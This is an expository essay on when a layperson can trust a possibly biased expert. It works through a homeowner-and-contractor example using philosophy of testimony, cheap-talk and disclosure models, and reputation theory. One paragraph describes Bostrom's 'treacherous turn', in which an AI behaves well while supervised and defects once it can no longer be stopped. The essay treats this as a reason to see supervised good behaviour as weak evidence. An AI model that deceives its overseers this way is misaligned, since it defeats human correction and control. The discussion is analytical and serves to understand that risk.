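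This works for faults that a customer can see for himself. Levy gives an example where it fails. If your new brake pads work well, you know your mechanic is good at fitting them, but not whether you needed them. Similarly, a contractor who repairs only sound houses will have a perfect record, because those houses wouldn't have sunk anyway. A later section covers track records in more detail.

### When sincerity is also in doubt

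Guerrero calls the homeowner's situation a *strategic expertise* context. Both people know that one of them is ignorant of the subject, that the ignorance comes from a difference in expertise, and that because their interests don't fully align, the ignorant one has some reason not to trust the other completely. Patients, legal clients, voters and car owners are often in this position. Guerrero complains that philosophers of testimony have mostly studied easier cases, such as a stranger giving directions, where it seems reasonable to believe what you hear unless you have a special reason not to.

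Guerrero argues that this default doesn't carry over to strategic expertise. Even if the contractor knows that the house is sinking and says so, the homeowner doesn't come to know it just by believing her, because he could easily have met one who said the same thing to make a sale. He needs some further check, and Guerrero separates four questions he might ask: whether she is an expert, whether she is more expert than someone else, whether she is telling him the truth as she sees it, and whether this particular advice is likely to be accurate. Even if she is an expert, and more expert than someone else, she may not be telling him the truth as she sees it.

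To judge an expert's sincerity, Guerrero suggests looking at their record of "epistemic integrity". Bad signs include faking data, quoting opponents out of context, repeating claims after a public refutation without responding to it, and offering opinions for hire. A clean record is weaker evidence than any of these, since it may only mean that nobody has looked, and few people keep such records on, for example, local builders.

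Guerrero therefore wants institutions to do more of the vetting. He proposes a public database of experts' credentials, successes and lapses, whose entries other people could contest or confirm. Courts and journalists could then pick experts from it at random, so that nobody could choose the one who suited them. He also discusses ways of giving the expert a stake in the outcome. In one story, the officials responsible for protecting China Southern Airlines from the millennium bug were on a plane in the air as the year 2000 began. He adds that giving experts a stake removes the need for trust instead of showing when trust is justified, and that it requires a result that non-experts can observe. Because of that requirement, the homeowner's most obvious safeguard, a guarantee from the contractor that his walls would not sink after the repair, would fail. If the house had never been sinking,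 the contractor would risk nothing by giving the guarantee.

### Whether novices can use these tests

Levy argues that novices can't use Goldman's tests as an independent check on whom to trust, because applying them properly takes the expertise they lack.

He makes the point most clearly about independence. Scientists depend on one another all the time. A biologist may accept the theory of evolution partly on trust, use co-authors' results that she couldn't reproduce herself, and ignore lines of research because others in her field have given up on them. Most of this is good practice. People who reject the consensus on climate change call it groupthink. To show that they are wrong, you would have to know how much deference is appropriate in climate science, and the right amount differs between fields. The other tests have similar problems. Dissenters can cite people with excellent credentials,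 such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and they accuse mainstream scientists of being motivated by grant money.

Experts are unreliable when they judge questions outside their own field, a practice philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Levy thinks a novice who decides between experts is doing much the same thing with even less to go on. When people apply tests for choosing an expert, he says, they are really extending trust they already have. They look for credentials from institutions they trust and discount funding from sources they distrust. People who trust the wrong institutions do this too, and applying the tests more carefully wouldn't help them.

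This is persuasive for long public disputes in which one side has spent money imitating the marks of expertise. But Levy himself remarks that if a test could easily settle a dispute, people would usually have settled it already. The tests therefore work worst in the disputes that last, and those disputes are a poor guide to how well the tests work elsewhere, such as when a homeowner chooses a surveyor, where nobody has founded a fake professional institute to deceive that one person.

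The homeowner can also benefit from a test without understanding why it works. Suppose that 60% of honest contractors and 20% of sellers belong to a trade body that expels members for needless repairs. Membership then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of honesty, even if he has never read the rules. As Levy could reply, he would still have to trust somebody for those percentages, but it matters whether he gets them from the contractor or from someone she didn't choose.

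### Replacing your own judgment or adding to it

Even if the receiver is satisfied that the contractor is both expert and honest, he still has to decide what to do with his own opinion. According to the *preemption thesis*, an authority's judgment should replace the receiver's own reasons, not just be added to them. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. The receiver doesn't have to forget his own reasons. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that he is in a hurry, but he doesn't weigh his hurry against the law.

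The main support for the thesis is what Lackey calls the Track Record Argument. Suppose the homeowner is right about cracks 60% of the time and the contractor 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 42% of cracks, and the contractor will be right in six out of seven of those cases, so whenever the homeowner overrules her, he is probably making a mistake. Zagzebski compares people with rats. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, people who have to predict the next flash tend to guess green 75% of the time, which makes them right about 62% of the time. Rats guess green every time and are right 75% of the time.

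Lackey objects that this shows at most that you should always follow the authority, which you could do by giving her word enough weight to always outweigh your own reasons, without setting those reasons aside. Lackey also thinks you could do better than the rats by following the authority except when you are certain, or know, that the authority is wrong. Zagzebski accepts something like this. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you may conclude that he isn't an authority after all. Lackey replies that you can reach that conclusion only by weighing what he said against what you already believed.

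Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, doubts that the exception would help. Laypeople are often certain and wrong, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. The exception improves the homeowner's record only if he is right more than half the time when he uses it, and by the numbers above he is right in one ordinary disagreement out of seven. He would probably be right often enough about the 4,000 pills, but not about the depth of a foundation.

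Hexsel defends a restricted form of a thesis from Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann. In their version, the receiver sets aside evidence only if it falls within the authority's field and he has no reason to think she has ignored it. The argument is that she has already taken such evidence into account and is better at judging it, so if he gives it any weight of his own, he will move from her estimate to one he has reason to think is less accurate.

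That seems correct for an honest authority, and careful weighing gives the same result. Once he knows her honest estimate, evidence she has already used properly has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change his estimate further. On either view, he can still count evidence she never asked about, such as the neighbour's trench.

Lackey prefers to think of experts as advisers whose word is evidence to be weighed with everything else. Her model is the expert witness in court, whose testimony jurors must consider but need not accept. Good advisers, in her view, explain their reasons, listen and answer questions. She describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague. The oncologist may well know that the diagnosis is right, but Lackey thinks she is in no position to assert it, because she couldn't answer the patient's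 questions.

### Testing both views on an adviser of unknown motive

In a later paper, Lackey argued that the preemption thesis leaves people defenceless against predatory experts. One of her examples is an American gynaecologist who used his medical expertise to sexually assault patients over thirty years. Suppose such a doctor tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice. Whether it is standard is a medical question, so the thesis seems to require her to believe him and ignore all her evidence to the contrary.

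Hexsel answers that the thesis concerns what an authority believes, and that the doctor doesn't believe what he is saying. Even without medical knowledge, the patient can also reason that the doctor would call the procedure standard whether or not he was assaulting her, so his claim is no evidence that he isn't assaulting her.

The reply protects the patient but makes the thesis much less useful. An honest contractor and a seller would both say that a sinking house is sinking. If the homeowner doesn't know which of them he is dealing with, he doesn't know what she believes, and he can't apply the thesis until he has worked out her motive some other way. Elizabeth Fricker, whom Guerrero quotes, says that you must prefer an expert's judgment to your own if you have good grounds to trust her sincerity. Guerrero asks what you should do when you lack those grounds.

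Weighing gives an answer in that case. Let *h* be the probability that she is honest, given what she has said, *c* the estimate she states, and *q* the estimate he would hold if her word were worthless. Assuming that an honest contractor has taken his evidence into account, his estimate should be

P(house is sinking) = *hc* + (1 − *h*)*q*.

Suppose she says 90%. The homeowner has noticed that all his doors still close easily, which is true of 80% of sound houses and 20% of sinking ones. If he started from a one-in-five chance that the house is sinking, the doors alone would bring him down to about 6%. How much they should affect his answer after he hears hers depends on how likely he thinks she is to be lying. If he is certain that she is honest and has considered the doors, *h* is 1 and he should say 90%, as the preemption thesis requires. If he gives her an even chance of being honest,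 he should say 48%, compared with 55% if he hadn't noticed the doors. The doors should also make him a little more suspicious of her, which would lower the figure further.

This favours Lackey's view of how to use an expert's word, but her advice on finding a good expert is weaker. She says that even if you can't tell which of two experts is more reliable, you can tell which one explains things more clearly, listens better and takes your concerns more seriously. Those are good qualities in an honest adviser, but a seller would practise them too. A clear explanation is poor evidence of honesty, since the oncologist who can't explain her colleague's diagnosis is telling the truth and the prepared contractor can explain anything.

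### What deference costs

Deferring to an adviser can be a mistake in the long run even when the adviser is right, partly because the person deferring may never come to understand the subject. Grundmann's chapter *Experts* describes Max, who knows nothing about advanced mathematics but has a friend, a world-famous mathematician, who immediately answers all his questions. Max can correctly answer almost any mathematical question, but he isn't an expert because he can't work anything out for himself. A homeowner who asks the contractor about every crack won't learn to assess cracks himself either, and he lacks Max's good reason to trust the answers.

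The example also suggests how to think about whether an AI system could be an authority. The definition that Grundmann proposes in response requires an expert to have more evidence than most people, to be better at reasoning from it, and to be sufficiently competent as a result. A system that only repeated what human experts had written would be another Max. One that reasoned reliably from new evidence could qualify. The difference matters for deference, because the receiver should set his own evidence aside only if the adviser has taken it into account, and a system that only repeats other people's conclusions can't do that. Neither system's competence would show whose interests its advice served. Levy notes that he can tell when ChatGPT has broken down, without understanding how it works, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. A fluent wrong answer is much harder to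 notice. (A later section covers how far people really do depend on AI systems.)

Deference also makes errors harder to notice. Lackey asks how an authority's claim could strike you as outrageous if you have set aside everything you would compare it with. Constantin and Grundmann's version partly avoids this problem, since it lets you keep using evidence from outside the authority's field. But some people have learned nearly everything they know from the authority. Lackey points out that someone who grew up among white supremacists may reflect as honestly as she can and still conclude that her community is the best guide to the truth, because she is reasoning from its beliefs.

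Continuing to think for yourself can also be risky. Paulina Sliwa argues that someone who worries that her moral judgment is biased shouldn't deliberate further after taking good advice, because the same bias may help her explain the advice away. The homeowner would rather not pay for a repair, so he should expect to find reasons against it convincing.

Lackey's final worry is that if you later stop trusting the authority, you may have little else to base a judgment on, because while you deferred you had no need to look for other evidence or hear opposing views. The homeowner's position could be even worse, because acting on the advice can destroy the evidence. Once the contractor has strengthened the foundations, the crack will stay still whether or not the house was ever sinking. He will probably be pleased with the result and trust her more next time.

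## What an adviser's interests tell you

So far the contractor has been either honest or a pure seller who recommends the repair to everybody. Many advisers fall in between. They want the customer to do well, but they also want a slightly bigger job. If the customer knows exactly how far an adviser's interests differ from his, he can work out how much of what she says to believe.

### Cheap talk

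*Cheap talk* means messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver can't verify. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a share *x* of the foundation needs strengthening, and *x* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The contractor can see *x*. The homeowner can't, but he has to choose what share *a* to pay for. His loss is (*a* − *x*)², so a large error in either direction hurts him much more than a small one. The contractor's loss is (*a* − *x* − *b*)², so her ideal share is always *b* more than the house needs. Both know *b*.

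She can't simply tell him the number. If he believed her, she would add *b* to it. If he expected that and subtracted *b*, she would add 2*b*, and so on.

Vague statements can work better, because she can then exaggerate only by a large jump. Suppose she calls the job small when *x* is below a cut-off *t*, and large otherwise. If he hears "small", *x* could be anything from 0 to *t*, so his best choice is the middle, *t*/2. If he hears "large", his best choice is (1 + *t*)/2. When *x* is exactly *t*, she must be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise she would want to switch words for houses just to one side of the cut-off. She would like him to strengthen *t* + *b*, so *t* + *b* must be halfway between his two responses, which gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

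With *b* = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.4. If the house needs 0.3, she wants him to strengthen 0.35. Saying "small" gets her 0.2, which is closer to 0.35 than the 0.7 she would get by saying "large", so she tells the truth.

The same condition applies at every cut-off when there are more than two messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture slides on cheap talk, shows that it reduces to

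*t*ₙ₊₁ = 2*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*,

which means that each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length *d*, then *N* intervals fill the scale when *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. Since *d* has to be positive, *N* distinguishable messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

For *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so she can use at most three. The lowest interval then has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and the next two have lengths 5/15 and 8/15. This puts the cut-offs at 2/15 and 7/15, and the homeowner responds to the three messages by strengthening about 7%, 30% or 73% of the foundation. He learns a lot about small jobs and much less about large ones. Once *b* reaches 1/4, even two messages are impossible and he learns nothing, although they still agree that a worse house needs more work.

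The model also has an equilibrium in which he ignores her, so she says anything she likes. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that the most informative equilibrium is the natural one to expect, and both parties prefer it here. (In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the result.) Her bias hurts her too: with *b* = 0.05, her average loss is about seven times what it would be if she could commit to telling him the exact number.

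### When to let the adviser decide

Wolitzky notes that more outcomes become possible if the receiver commits in advance to a way of deciding. The simplest such commitment is to let the adviser decide. The table compares the homeowner's average loss when he does this with his average loss when he listens to her and then decides himself. It gives each loss as a percentage of what he would lose by ignoring her and strengthening half the foundation.

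| Her bias *b* | Messages she can use | Loss if she advises | Loss if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 37% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 73% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 63% |

He does better in every row by letting her decide, because he pays for a slightly oversized repair but keeps all the benefit of her knowledge. This is a stronger argument for deference than most in the previous section, since it holds even though he knows she is biased. But he has to keep his word, because if she expects him to trim her figure afterwards, she will inflate it and they will be back to cheap talk.

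He also has to be right about her bias, *b*. If he let a pure seller decide, she would strengthen the whole foundation of every house, and his average loss would be four times what it would be if he ignored her. If he thinks there is a one-in-four chance that she is a pure seller and a three-in-four chance that her bias is 0.05, he would do slightly better to ignore her than to let her decide.

### When more knowledge makes advice worse

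In the cheap-talk model, the contractor's perfect knowledge of *x* is part of the problem. In Wolitzky's example with only four possible states, a slightly biased adviser can tell the whole truth because she can't distort it by just a little.

The same can happen if the adviser's knowledge is coarse. Suppose that *b* = 0.1 and that the contractor can only tell which quarter of the scale *x* lies in, and the homeowner knows this. If *x* is in the lowest quarter, the contractor's best guess is 0.125 and she would like him to strengthen 0.225. Telling the truth gets her 0.125, which is closer to that than the 0.375 she would get by claiming the next quarter, so she tells the truth. His loss is then 6% of what it would be if he ignored her, compared with 37% if the contractor had the same bias but was perfectly informed. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a theory of policy advice, describes a similar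 tension between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect.

This doesn't mean he should look for an ignorant contractor. One who could tell only the top half of the scale from the bottom half would leave him with 25% of the loss. If the expert's bias were only 0.01, her advice would be better than either less knowledgeable contractor's.

### Questions on which a biased adviser has no side

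A strongly biased adviser may still be useful on some questions. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) show that experts with strong biases can communicate credibly when there are several things to talk about. Wolitzky gives their example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one. The value to the buyer of each good, and of not buying, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller only wants to make a sale. She would praise either good without limit, so the buyer learns nothing from her praise. But she has no reason to lie about which good is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the buyer better off too.

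The homeowner could therefore ask her which of two repairs would suit his house better, even if he doesn't trust her on whether it needs a repair at all. This works only if she earns the same from both. For roughly this reason, Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, since even a slight preference between the goods could determine what the adviser says.

### When the adviser can prove what she says

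*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from a second family of models, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the contractor has had a gauge on the crack for a year. It recorded between 0 and 10 millimetres of movement, with every value equally likely, and more movement means a stronger case for the repair. She can show the homeowner the record or keep it to herself, but she can't forge it.

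If she always kept quiet, he would guess 5 millimetres. A contractor with a higher reading would then want to show it. Once he realises this, he takes silence to mean a reading below 5, and guesses 2.5. Now any contractor with a reading above 2.5 wants to show it, so he lowers his guess again. This continues until only a contractor with a reading of zero has no reason to speak. Economists call this *unravelling*.

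Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version of this result. His salesman earns more commission the more the buyer buys, and has several pieces of data about the product. He may conceal any of them or be vague, but he may not say anything false. In every equilibrium where the buyer draws sensible conclusions from the salesman's report, the salesman discloses everything relevant. He would never choose a report that made the product look worse than the full truth would, so the buyer never underestimates it. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so he can't overestimate it either.

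Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, and he treats vague claims the same way. If the salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

This result is much better for the receiver than the one under cheap talk, because even a contractor with a very large bias shows him everything. But the result assumes that he can tell when she is concealing something. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests a model in which the buyer can't tell how much data the salesman has, but doesn't develop it.

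Suppose half of all gauges fail, so the contractor's silence may just mean that she has no reading. She will show any reading above about 4.1 millimetres and hide the rest. When she says nothing, the homeowner's best guess is also 4.1, so she can make a crack that hasn't moved at all seem moderately worrying. Even if only one gauge in ten fails, she can hide any reading below 2.4 millimetres.

The homeowner is worse off than this, because he may not know that such gauges exist. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest he has heard. To judge the product, he also needs to know how many others there are. Suppose the contractor names three facts, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 as evidence for the repair, and any fact about a house is equally likely to score anything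 from 0 to 1. If those are the only facts, the average is 0.8. If there are ten, the homeowner should expect the other seven to average 0.35, which lowers the overall average to about 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 of a typical house. With a hundred facts, it is about 0.36.

He also needs to know which decision she wants him to make. If she might be trying to talk him out of a repair, perhaps because a friend of hers hopes to buy the house cheaply, he can't tell whether she is withholding a small reading or a large one, so he has no worst case to assume.

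He can partly fix the first problem by asking someone else what evidence a competent contractor would normally collect from a cracked house. He can then ask her for each item and be suspicious of any she doesn't produce. The list won't help if he is wrong about which way she is biased.

### Competition between interested advisers

The homeowner could also hear from someone with a different interest. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when their claims can be verified. They find that a receiver may not need competition if he is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, because his scepticism is enough. If he is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition doesn't generally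 solve the problem, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if he is trying to advance their welfare, as an arbitrator might be.

Suppose an insurer would have to pay for the repair, so it wants the homeowner to think the crack has moved as little as possible. Both the insurer and the contractor have the gauge record, and the homeowner is naive and believes whatever they show him. If the reading is 4 millimetres and he thinks it is 6, the insurer will show him the record. If he thinks it is 2, the contractor will. Any mistake he makes about the reading is bad for one of them, who can correct it with the record.

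A second contractor wouldn't have the same effect, because both contractors would gain by keeping quiet about a reading of 1 millimetre if the homeowner would otherwise guess 5. An insurer that had never inspected the house wouldn't have the same effect either, since it would have nothing to show him. So when he chooses a second adviser, he should ask who would lose money if the first one misled him, and whether that person has seen the evidence.

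Competition between advisers helps less when they can't prove what they say. In theory, a receiver could still get the truth from two advisers who both know it by asking them separately and threatening to do something they would both hate if their answers differed. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders", and says it isn't necessarily realistic to assume that one punishment is bad for everybody. The threat also depends on both advisers seeing exactly the same thing, since otherwise two honest contractors could be punished for measuring a crack slightly differently. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) requires equilibria to survive some noise in what the advisers observe. The receiver then can't learn everything, because each adviser reports only a range that contains the truth, as a single adviser does. Consulting advisers whose biases are small and opposite still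 helps.

(A later section covers set-ups in which two advisers can challenge individual steps of each other's arguments.)

### When the bias itself is unknown

All of this assumes that the homeowner knows what the contractor wants. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, drop that assumption. Their adviser is a financial analyst whose incentives may or may not match the investor's. They find that any uncertainty about those incentives, however slight, prevents the analyst from revealing everything. Coarse categories, like brokerages' share ratings, arise in equilibrium. Under some conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investor's can credibly convey bad news about a share but never good news.

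A simplified version with the contractor shows why. With probability *s* she is a pure seller, who wants the homeowner to strengthen as much as possible. Otherwise she wants exactly what he wants. If he believed every figure, the seller would always say 100%. So high figures lose their credibility, and an honest contractor whose customer really does need a large repair can't tell him so in a way that the seller couldn't copy. In the equilibrium, he believes any figure up to a ceiling, and treats every higher figure as if it were the ceiling, which is

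1 / (1 + √*s*).

If there is an even chance that the contractor is a seller, the homeowner will pay to strengthen at most 59% of the foundation. The limit is 76% if the chance is 10%, and still only 91% if it is 1%. Sellers therefore harm even homeowners who hire an honest contractor. If she finds that 90% of the foundation needs strengthening, a homeowner who sees an even chance that she is a seller will pay for only 59%, however good her reasons.

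Below the ceiling, he learns the exact figure, because the seller never gives a low figure and so one can only come from an honest contractor. Meng makes the same point about analysts: if the misaligned ones always report high, a low report must come from an analyst who is aligned with the investor.

### Advice against interest

The result is also easy to see with likelihood ratios. In the first section, an even chance that the contractor was a pure seller cut the ratio for her recommendation from 9 to 1.7. Now suppose that she tells him *not* to repair. An honest contractor of ordinary skill says this about 90% of sound houses and 10% of sinking ones, and a seller never says it, so the ratio in favour of the house being sound is

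[(1 − *s*) × 0.9] / [(1 − *s*) × 0.1] = 9.

The chance that she is a seller cancels out, so her advice against the repair counts as much as it would if he trusted her completely. It lowers the probability that the house is sinking from 20% to under 3%. Her skill also has its full effect again, and if she were nearly faultless, the ratio would be 99.

Investors seem to react more strongly to bad news than to good news from an analyst who may be biased towards optimism, with a wider gap when they are more suspicious. Blanes i Vidal (2003) predicted both patterns with a model and found them in a large database of earnings forecasts. The findings don't show whether investors adjust by the right amount.

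The homeowner could keep asking contractors until one advises against the repair. Le Quement studies receivers who consult one expert after another in the hope of finding a truthful one. This is a sensible strategy, but the homeowner has to count all the answers he gets. If half of contractors are sellers and the rest have ordinary skill, each has a 5% chance of advising against the repair of a sinking house. If he asks ten of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will do so by mistake. If he remembers only that somebody advised against the repair, that result is about 2.5 times as likely when the house isn't sinking as when it is, compared with 9 times if the first contractor he asked had advised against it.

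He also has to know what her interest really is. She may be turning the work down because she is too busy. If 5% of contractors advise against every repair for some such reason, 50% are sellers and 45% are honest, the ratio falls from 9 to 4.8. She may also give up a small gain for a larger one. "You don't need new foundations, just some resin under this corner" sounds like advice against interest, but she might earn more per day from resin. The harder it is for him to see her margins, the easier it is for her to choose advice that only looks costly to her. (She may also want a good name for later business, which the next section covers.)

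### Payment tied to outcomes

Instead of working out what the adviser wants, the homeowner could try to change it by paying her according to how things turn out. He has to pay for an outcome that good advice makes more likely. Milgrom shows how this can go wrong in a model of an employer who can see the profit from a venture but not how hard the agent worked. If higher profits are always evidence of more effort, the best fee rises with profit. But suppose profit is the sum of effort, which can be anything from 0 to 0.9, and luck, which is either 0 or 1. Paying more for a profit of 1.0 than for a profit of 0.1 would then reward the agent for doing nothing, because he can reach 1.0 only through luck and no effort, while 0.1 takes some effort.

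A bonus for walls that stay still after the repair has the same fault. If the walls stay still in 85% of sinking houses and 99% of sound ones, the bonus is slightly more likely to pay out for needless work.

The homeowner does better to tie the adviser's payment to her diagnosis, and to settle it before she starts the repair. In the second section, a gauge showed noticeable movement over the winter in 80% of sinking houses and 10% of sound ones. Suppose the adviser hands over a deposit worth half her profit on the job. If the crack moves, she gets the deposit back and does the repair; otherwise she loses both the deposit and the job. When she knows the house is sinking, she can expect to make 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 70% of her usual profit. When she knows it is sound, she can expect to lose 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 35% of that profit, so it no longer pays her to recommend the repair.

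Even an honest adviser bears some risk under this arrangement, so she may want a higher price or refuse. Refusing is therefore only weak evidence that she is a seller. The arrangement also works only if the homeowner can observe the outcome himself, she can't influence it, and the deposit outweighs anything else she might gain by misleading him.

### What visible incentives leave open

Honest and dishonest contractors both profit from repairs, so a contractor's incentive to recommend them is no evidence of whether she is honest. The homeowner can infer from it only that if she is misleading him, she is probably recommending repairs he doesn't need.

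Financial analysts tend to be more optimistic about a company when their own firm underwrites its shares. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, give two possible explanations. The analysts may be trying to win or reward the company's business, or the company may have picked an underwriter whose analyst already liked its shares. An investor who sees only the connection and the favourable report can't tell which explanation is right. In the second case the analyst is sincere, but she may still be wrong, and the investor is hearing from someone the company selected for her opinion.

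An adviser's motive can also be hidden. Malmendier and Shanthikumar tried to separate analysts who deliberately distort their advice from those who are sincerely too optimistic. Their "two-tongues metric" compares each analyst's recommendations with their earnings forecasts. A sincere optimist should be optimistic in both, while a strategic analyst may praise a share in public recommendations but give more sober forecasts, which professional investors follow more closely. The metric detected deliberate distortion beyond what the usual signs of a conflict of interest indicate.

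The homeowner could try something similar by finding out how the contractor described the job to the building inspector. If she told the inspector it was minor but told the homeowner it was urgent, she probably doesn't believe one of those things. If the two accounts match, he has learned less, because she may have expected him to compare them.

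## What a track record can and cannot show

Suppose the homeowner has used the same contractor for years. The contractor has made fifty recommendations about gutters, slipped tiles and damp patches, and all were right. Now she tells him the foundations are sinking. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence about an expert, and hers looks excellent.

### Fifty correct recommendations

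If the contractor were right only 80% of the time, and her mistakes were independent, the chance of her getting all fifty right would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The homeowner can therefore practically rule out that she is mediocre.

But suppose he started with a 90% chance that she is skilled and honest, and a 10% chance that she is skilled but dishonest, and patient enough to advise him well on small jobs until one is big enough to be worth lying about. Either kind of contractor would get all fifty right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his suspicion stays at 10%, as it would after five hundred correct recommendations about gutters.

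The record can even increase his suspicion. Suppose he had started with a 60% chance that she was skilled and honest, 30% that she was mediocre and 10% that she was waiting. The record rules out the possibility that she is mediocre, which raises the chance that she is waiting to 14%. That chance is higher still if a waiting contractor checks her small jobs so carefully that she never gets one wrong. An honest contractor who is right 98% of the time would have a spotless record after fifty jobs only 36% of the time, so a spotless record would raise the chance that she is waiting to 31%.

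These figures assume that a dishonest contractor is patient enough never to oversell a small job. If he oversold one in twenty, and the client always noticed, fifty clean jobs would cut the 10% chance that he is dishonest to under 1%. So a record on small jobs is good for detecting incompetent or impatient advisers, but it can't reveal a dishonest one who is patient.

### When it pays to spend a reputation

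Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone with uncertain motives. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate information or useful services, so even an opponent has a reason to be reliable for a while. The theory also describes when someone benefits from exploiting the reputation they have built.

Suppose the contractor makes the same profit from the homeowner every year, and each year there is a 10% chance that he moves away. His future business is then worth nine years' profit to her (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + ...). If he would be certain to discover a lie and never hire her again, lying is profitable only if it gains her more than that. She would therefore never lie about a gutter, but she might lie about a set of foundations.

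He can raise this limit by giving her more of his work, and Sobel's theory justifies long-term arrangements without binding contracts in this way. The limit falls if he is about to sell the house, because she then has no future business to lose. It also falls if he is unlikely to discover a lie. If he has only a 5% chance of discovering that a foundation repair was needless, lying costs her less than half a year's profit on average. Unlike this recommendation, her fifty good ones were about things he could check.

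In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an artificial intelligence that follows the same strategy. While it is weak, people can correct it or switch it off, so it has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer needs their trust. Bostrom calls the change in its behaviour the *treacherous turn*. The contractor has to wait for a large job, but the AI gets its opportunity by growing more powerful, and it may have no later business to protect. The argument gives a reason to treat good behaviour under supervision as weak evidence that an AI isn't following this strategy. It doesn't show how likely anyone is to build an AI that would follow it, and that estimate has to come from other evidence, just as the homeowner's 10% had to come from something other than the gutters.

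### When honest advisers protect their reputations

An honest contractor also wants people to believe her, and this can make her advice worse. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker thinks she may be biased in one particular direction. She advises him twice, and after the first decision he learns what the right answer was.

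Suppose the homeowner thinks the contractor is equally likely to be a pure seller or an honest one of ordinary skill, who judges 90% of houses correctly. The table shows the probability he should assign to the possibility that she is honest after he hears her advice and learns the truth about the house.

| Her advice | The house was sinking | The house was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 47% | 9% |
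| Don't repair | 100% | 100% |

A contractor who recommends a foundation repair loses some of the homeowner's trust even when she is right, because a contractor who only wanted to sell the work would have recommended it too. If she advises against the repair, she proves that she isn't just trying to sell it, even if the house then sinks. An honest contractor who can see that the foundations are failing might therefore keep quiet, entirely for the homeowner's sake, so that he will believe her about something more important later.

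Honest contractors who avoid recommending repairs to seem trustworthy defeat their own purpose if everyone expects it. A recommendation then carries less weight, so contractors who just want to sell repairs have less to gain from making one. Morris proves that if a later decision matters enough compared with the current one, the adviser conveys no information about the current one. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. She may recommend it anyway, to avoid seeming racist and losing her influence on other policies.

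Morris points out that the loss is certain only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. That is some comfort to the homeowner, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to judge an adviser by her record on small matters, because that is where she has most reason to think about appearances. Concern for reputation can also make biased advisers lie less and help the receiver identify them, and Morris finds that its overall effect can be good or bad.

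In one numerical example, a biased adviser lies most often when her reputation is either very bad or very good, because one more message then changes it little. When her reputation is in between, she tells the truth more often in order to improve it. A contractor would likewise have less to lose by lying to a homeowner who is already almost certain he can trust her.

The result depends on the kind of bias. If the dishonest adviser wanted the opposite of whatever was best for the homeowner, as in Sobel's model, an honest one would lose nothing by telling the truth. An honest adviser could also safely tell the truth if she could later prove what she had seen. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) describes circumstances in which reputation has the opposite effect, leading unbiased experts to deliberately take the unpopular position.

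### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

When an adviser gives probabilities, it can be hard to tell from her record even whether she knows anything. Suppose the contractor forecasts, for each of several houses, how likely the crack is to move over the winter. The homeowner then compares her average forecast with the share of cracks that moved.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how to pass this test without knowing anything about cracks. The contractor says 50% for the first house. If that crack moves, her forecasts total half a crack too few, so she says 100% for each house until a crack stays still. Her total is then half a crack too high, so she says 0% until one moves. After fifty houses, her average forecast is within one percentage point of the share of cracks that moved, whichever cracks those were.

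Her forecasts would be useless, and a better test would measure how often she is wrong when she says 100%. A *calibration* test does this by grouping forecasts by the probability she gave. Of the cracks she gave a 40% chance of moving, about 40% should have moved. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass this test by choosing some of her forecasts at random in the right way.

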